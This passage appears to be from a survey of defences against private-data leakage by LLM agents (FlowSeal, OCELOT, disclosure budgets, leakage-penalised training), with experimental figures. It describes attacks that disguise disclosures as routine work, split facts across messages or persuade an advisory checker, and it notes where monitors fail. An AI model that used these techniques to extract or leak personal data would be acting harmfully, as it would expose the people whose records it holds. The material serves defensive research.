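| Send only a short receipt | 0.528 | 0.035 | 0.954 |
| Minimum-Necessary Communication | 0.567 | 0.035 | 0.004 |

Minimum-Necessary Communication cut the attackers' excess accuracy from 0.326 to 0.035, but sending only a short receipt did the same. The reference monitor alone blocked nearly as many forbidden uses as the full system. The full system's advantage is that it both reduces what attackers can infer and blocks forbidden uses. Both matter, since rewriting the text reduced the excess accuracy to 0.063 but still let agents forward and store the result.

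Surprisingly, agents completed more tasks when they shared less. The three models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and they completed little more than a third of the tasks when they shared everything. Short, structured messages may have been easier for them to use, in which case stronger models might not show the same improvement.

Excess accuracy also leaves out whatever the public result reveals. If Ana's meetings always avoid the days after treatment, the agreed times may suggest that she is ill. An attacker can see those times with or without the internal messages, so they don't count towards the excess. The monitor controls only the channels that pass through it. A person who has read a message can still repeat it, even if the monitor stops another agent from forwarding it.

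### When no prepared message is safe

Messages that are harmless individually may together reveal a secret, so Xu and colleagues add a budget to a version of their system. Each message uses up the amount by which it raises the estimated risk, given everything the agent has already sent. Repeating a known fact may therefore use none of the budget. If a message would exceed the budget, the system looks for another or sends none.

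They varied the budget from 0.1 to 2, in units of estimated risk:

| Budget | Task success | Excess accuracy | Share of runs in which the system declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.421 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.548 | 0.035 | 0.094 |
| 1.0 | 0.567 | 0.048 | 0.052 |
| 2.0 | 0.565 | 0.062 | 0.047 |

A larger budget helped the agents complete tasks until it reached 1.0. Beyond that, it only increased leakage. No run exceeded its budget, but that guarantee covers only the estimated risk, so a revealing message can still pass if the estimator gives it a low score.

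Some tasks cannot succeed with a harmless receipt because the recipient needs part of the private evidence. A specialist assessing a patient, for instance, needs to know some of the symptoms. Xu and colleagues tested 400 cases from a set that includes tasks of this kind. Agents that shared everything completed 86.5% of the cases and exposed forbidden information in 58.4%. With Minimum-Necessary Communication, exposure fell to 4.2%, but completion fell to 68.4%.

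Another version can pass the private computation to a trusted broker, which returns only an approved result or an error code. This version used the broker in 41.6% of cases, raising success to 80.4% and reducing exposure to 1.6%. But the broker sees the private data, so the policy now depends on the broker being trustworthy. In the main experiment, however, the version with a broker completed only 37.8% of tasks, partly because the other agents often failed to continue their plans with the results the broker returned.

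"Minimum" in the system's name is relative to the candidates the application provides. If a programmer supplies only a full explanation and a two-paragraph summary, the system may correctly choose the summary, even though one word would have been enough. The programmer also decides which messages are sufficient and how to estimate their risk. Xu and colleagues do not claim a model can find the least revealing message among all possible sentences.

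### Checking free text before it leaves

Many agents must answer requests by writing text that nobody has prepared in advance. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) examines assistants that use the same model to handle such requests and to recognise when a disclosure would be improper. It describes attacks in which the attacker makes a disclosure look like ordinary work, infers facts from the agent's actions, or separates a request from the disclosure it causes.

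One existing defence instructs the model to follow a strict procedure for checking identity and obtaining consent. Earlier attacks obtained 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items under this defence, but the new ones obtained 43.8% to 75.6%. The procedure starts when the model recognises a request for information, so if an attacker prevents the model from recognising the request, it never reaches the steps that check for consent.

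Their own system, FlowSeal, moves the check outside the agent's conversation. The user's sensitive records carry labels that identify their owner. Ordinary code intercepts every call that would write or share data and looks up the recipient:

- If the owner trusts the recipient, the call goes ahead.
- If the owner has blocked the recipient, it fails.
- If the recipient is unknown, a separate language model compares the proposed text with the relevant private records and answers either "safe" or "blocked".

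The separate model does not receive the conversation, so an attacker can't persuade it directly that a disclosure is part of a legitimate task. The attacker may still influence the proposed text, which is one of the model's two inputs.

Shim and colleagues prove that no text derived from a sensitive record reaches an unauthorised recipient unless the checker wrongly classifies it as safe. The proof is short because every outgoing call must pass through the interceptor. The theorem does not establish how often the checker errs, which depends on the same problem of deciding what a sentence reveals. They acknowledge that the checker can miss paraphrased facts. An attacker might also split a fact across several messages that each look harmless.

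### A "declassify" function that releases nothing

FlowSeal names the checker's function `declassify`, but the function returns "safe" only if the text contains nothing derived from a protected record, so it does not permit the release of secrets. Suppose Ana's calendar is protected and a stranger asks her assistant for a meeting on Thursday. The checker should pass "Thank you for your message" but reject "Ana is busy on Thursday", even if Ana would be happy to release that fact.

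The function therefore reduces label creep by identifying text that does not need the strict label on the agent's context. Declassification usually means releasing information that does come from a secret.

Releases in FlowSeal depend on the owner's consent. The agent asks the owner whether it may send particular records to a particular recipient. If the owner approves, the formal definition updates the recipient's label for those records, but it also moves the recipient into the trusted group, to which the agent may always write. An implementation therefore has to tie each consent to the records it covers, or a recipient approved for a calendar entry could also receive a medical file.

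FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items under the eight attacks that Shim and colleagues tried. It completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five existing defences, which leaked 13.3% to 54.7% of items under the new attacks. None of these tasks asked for sensitive information, so the comparison shows that FlowSeal seldom blocks harmless work but doesn't test whether it can release the right part of a secret.

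Shim and colleagues also tested authorised releases by changing the attackers' requests into legitimate ones and having the owners consent whenever the agent asked. FlowSeal delivered 32.7% of the authorised items, while four other defences delivered between 61.0% and 85.6%. This was mainly because the agent asked for consent less often with FlowSeal, averaging 0.71 requests per run compared with about one for the other defences. FlowSeal is therefore much better at preventing unauthorised releases than at carrying out authorised ones.

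The checker also allows FlowSeal to do ordinary work. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that blocked every message to an unknown recipient, the system completed no tasks, because the owners in that test ignored requests for consent. When the rule instead allowed every such message, one of the attacks obtained 24.9% of the sensitive items, up from 0.5%.

In a smaller test on real email and document accounts, Shim and colleagues compared FlowSeal with an existing defence that uses a model to judge whether each flow satisfies the norms of contextual integrity. One of their attacks obtained 34.7% of the sensitive items against the existing defence and none against FlowSeal. The existing defence only advised the agent, which could still send the text after a negative judgement. In the traces Shim and colleagues describe, the model also approved some improper flows because the attacker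 had described them as appropriate.

### A budget for inferences

A checker that examines each message separately may miss what several messages reveal together. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who obtains customer names, purchase records and insurance information from different agents. No single answer is harmful, but together they reveal that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for possible heart problems.

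A system could instead keep an account of how much an observer can infer. Xie and Li (2026), in *OCELOT*, measure the cost of each release by how much it improves an attacker's best guess. For a secret *S* and a message *m*, the cost in bits is

log₂(max P(*S* = *s* | *m*) / max P(*S* = *s*)),

where each maximum is over the possible values *s* of the secret. This resembles the min-entropy leak, except that it measures one particular message instead of an average over all possible messages. Suppose that Ana has one of eight equally likely conditions. If a message raises the probability of the likeliest condition from 1/8 to 1/2, it costs 2 bits.

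Nobody knows these probabilities for a real reader, so Xie and Li use two language models as substitutes. The models read many sample messages and estimate how probable each value of the secret is. OCELOT then sets a cost for each type of release near the high end of the measured values. The system can apply five operations to a piece of private data:

| Operation | Example for a date of birth |
|---|---|
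| Release unchanged | "14 May 1981" |
| Generalise | "Born in the 1980s" |
| Substitute | "Date of birth on file for this booking", a prepared phrase that does not depend on the date |
| Redact | "[REDACTED]" |
| Drop | The message omits the date entirely |

OCELOT excludes paraphrase. Xie and Li argue that a paraphrase either keeps the meaning the task needs, and so leaks as much as the original, or loses that meaning and fails the task. The system therefore controls semantic declassification by limiting the agent to operations whose leakage was measured in advance.

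For each outgoing message, a local language model identifies the private facts and suggests operations. A deterministic program then checks the suggestions and calculates how much of the budget the message would use. If the model has failed to label a required field, the program treats that field as highly sensitive. The same message uses more of the budget when the recipient is less trusted, and might use four times as much if it goes to a suspected attacker. If the total would exceed the budget, the program tries a less revealing version or blocks the message.

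### What the budget guarantees

If *B* is the budget and *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ are the costs of the messages sent so far, OCELOT guarantees that

*c*₁ + … + *c*ₖ ≤ *B*.

This holds whatever the language models do, because ordinary code adds up the costs and blocks any message that would push the total over the limit. Xie and Li found no violations in 22,585 runs, as expected from the design.

An attacker may still learn more than *B* bits if some releases leak more than the number of bits assigned to them, and Xie and Li can only test for this. When they tested with the same models that had assigned the numbers, the numbers were high enough for 96.6% of releases. Against two stronger models, they were high enough for 92.1%, or 95.3% with an additional safety margin. A future attacker may be better at inference than any of these models, or may have information about Ana that the models lacked.

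To add the costs, Xie and Li also assume that the facts in a message provide independent evidence about the secret, unless someone has declared a connection between them and measured their joint cost. Without that declaration, an encrypted message and its one-time pad would each count as 0 bits, although together they reveal the whole message. Biskup and colleagues' monitor avoids this problem, but it needs a precise model of the data and of the recipient's prior knowledge.

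The size of the budget matters too. Xie and Li compare systems using a budget of 4 bits, which can make an attacker's best guess up to 16 times as likely to be right. Like any budget in bits, this is strict for a long random key but does not protect a yes-or-no fact whose answers are equally likely, such as whether Ana has a condition.

A task may also require releasing a complete secret. In Xie and Li's example, an agent buys a plane ticket and sends the airline the passenger's name and date of birth. They assign these placeholder values of 1.2 and 1.4 bits, which fit within a 4-bit limit. But if the passenger is equally likely to have been born on any day in an 80-year period, the date alone contains nearly 15 bits, so a 4-bit limit on what the airline learns would prevent the agent from sending it. A policy needs a separate exception for such recipients, and Xie and Li exclude releases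 to required services from their reported leakage figures.

On those figures, OCELOT leaked an average of 0.31 bits and completed 91.3% of tasks in Xie and Li's own test set. CaMeL, which either releases a field in full or blocks it, leaked 0.52 bits and completed 62.3%. Two filters based on contextual integrity, which judge each message separately, leaked more than 4 bits in about 40% of runs. Xie and Li had used the rules that OCELOT enforces to help create the test set, so they also tested it on 200 tasks written and labelled by people. OCELOT's leakage rose to 0.61 bits and its completion rate fell to 85.4%.

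### Do disclosures really accumulate?

Budgets are most useful if a long series of messages gradually reveals a secret. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed agents for up to 20 turns and found no evidence that disclosures accumulated steadily. Across all channels, 62.2% of first-time disclosures occurred between the first and third turns, and later turns added relatively little.

This result does not rule out the attack on John's privacy, because the study counted individual protected values as agents disclosed them, and several harmless facts can support an inference even when none of them is a protected value. But the result does suggest that a budget that becomes strict only late in a conversation may miss much of the damage, so a system has to assess the first few messages as carefully as the later ones.

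*Answer-Only Disclosure* (2026) applies a budget to the answer itself. A local model can read private documents, while a cloud model sees nothing private except what appears in the answer. A ledger counts each answer against the budget by how far its wording departs from what a public reference model would have produced, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

Without a budget, the system revealed a planted secret code in 46 of 48 attempts to extract it. With a budget of 16 nats, it never did. Most ordinary answers used less than this, with a median of 10 nats, or about 14 bits. A random four-digit PIN contains 13.3 bits, so the amount a typical answer used would be enough to reveal the whole PIN. The answer may reveal less than that, because the ledger gives an upper limit on disclosure relative to the reference model. Step-by-step answers to mathematics problems used 52 to 72 nats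 on average. A limit low enough to protect every short secret might therefore block many harmless answers.

### Training a chain of agents to leak less

Asif and Amiri try to reduce leakage during training instead of checking messages when agents send them. They consider a chain of agents in which each one has its own secret and passes its output to the next. Let *S*ᵢ be the secret of agent *i* and *O*ᵢ its output. The mutual information I(*O*ᵢ ; *S*ᵢ) measures how much the output reveals about the secret on average. Training minimises

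task error + β₁ I(*O*₁ ; *S*₁) + … + β_N I(*O*_N ; *S*_N),

where a larger β puts more weight on privacy for that agent.

They prove that if the agents' secrets are independent and agent *i* leaks at most εᵢ about its own secret, the final output leaks at most

2^(N−1) ε₁ + 2^(N−2) ε₂ + … + ε_N

about all the secrets together. With five agents that each leak at most 0.1, the limit is 3.1. Asif and Amiri conclude that leaks grow as they pass along the chain and that early agents matter most.

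An upper limit cannot show that this growth happens, and their own assumptions lead to a much lower one. The final output reveals at most ε_N about the last agent's secret. Whatever else it reveals must concern the earlier secrets, which the last agent knows about only through the previous agent's output. It therefore can't reveal more about them than that output did. Repeating the argument back to the first agent gives a limit of

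ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_N,

or 0.5 for the five agents. The doubling comes from the method of proof.

In one experiment, the average estimated amount that each agent leaked about its own secret rose from 0.49 in a chain of two agents to 1.05 in a chain of five. These averages do not measure how much the final output revealed about all the secrets. Training with the privacy terms reduced them to 0.06 and 0.14, but with two agents, the share of ordinary questions that the system answered correctly fell from 95% to 89%.

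The estimates come from a small neural network that learns to detect connections between outputs and secrets. If the network misses a connection, the estimate is too low, and training may teach an agent to hide information from this network but not from a better attacker. The experiments used small models, with two to seven billion parameters. After training, the method does not check individual messages or stop an agent from sending them.
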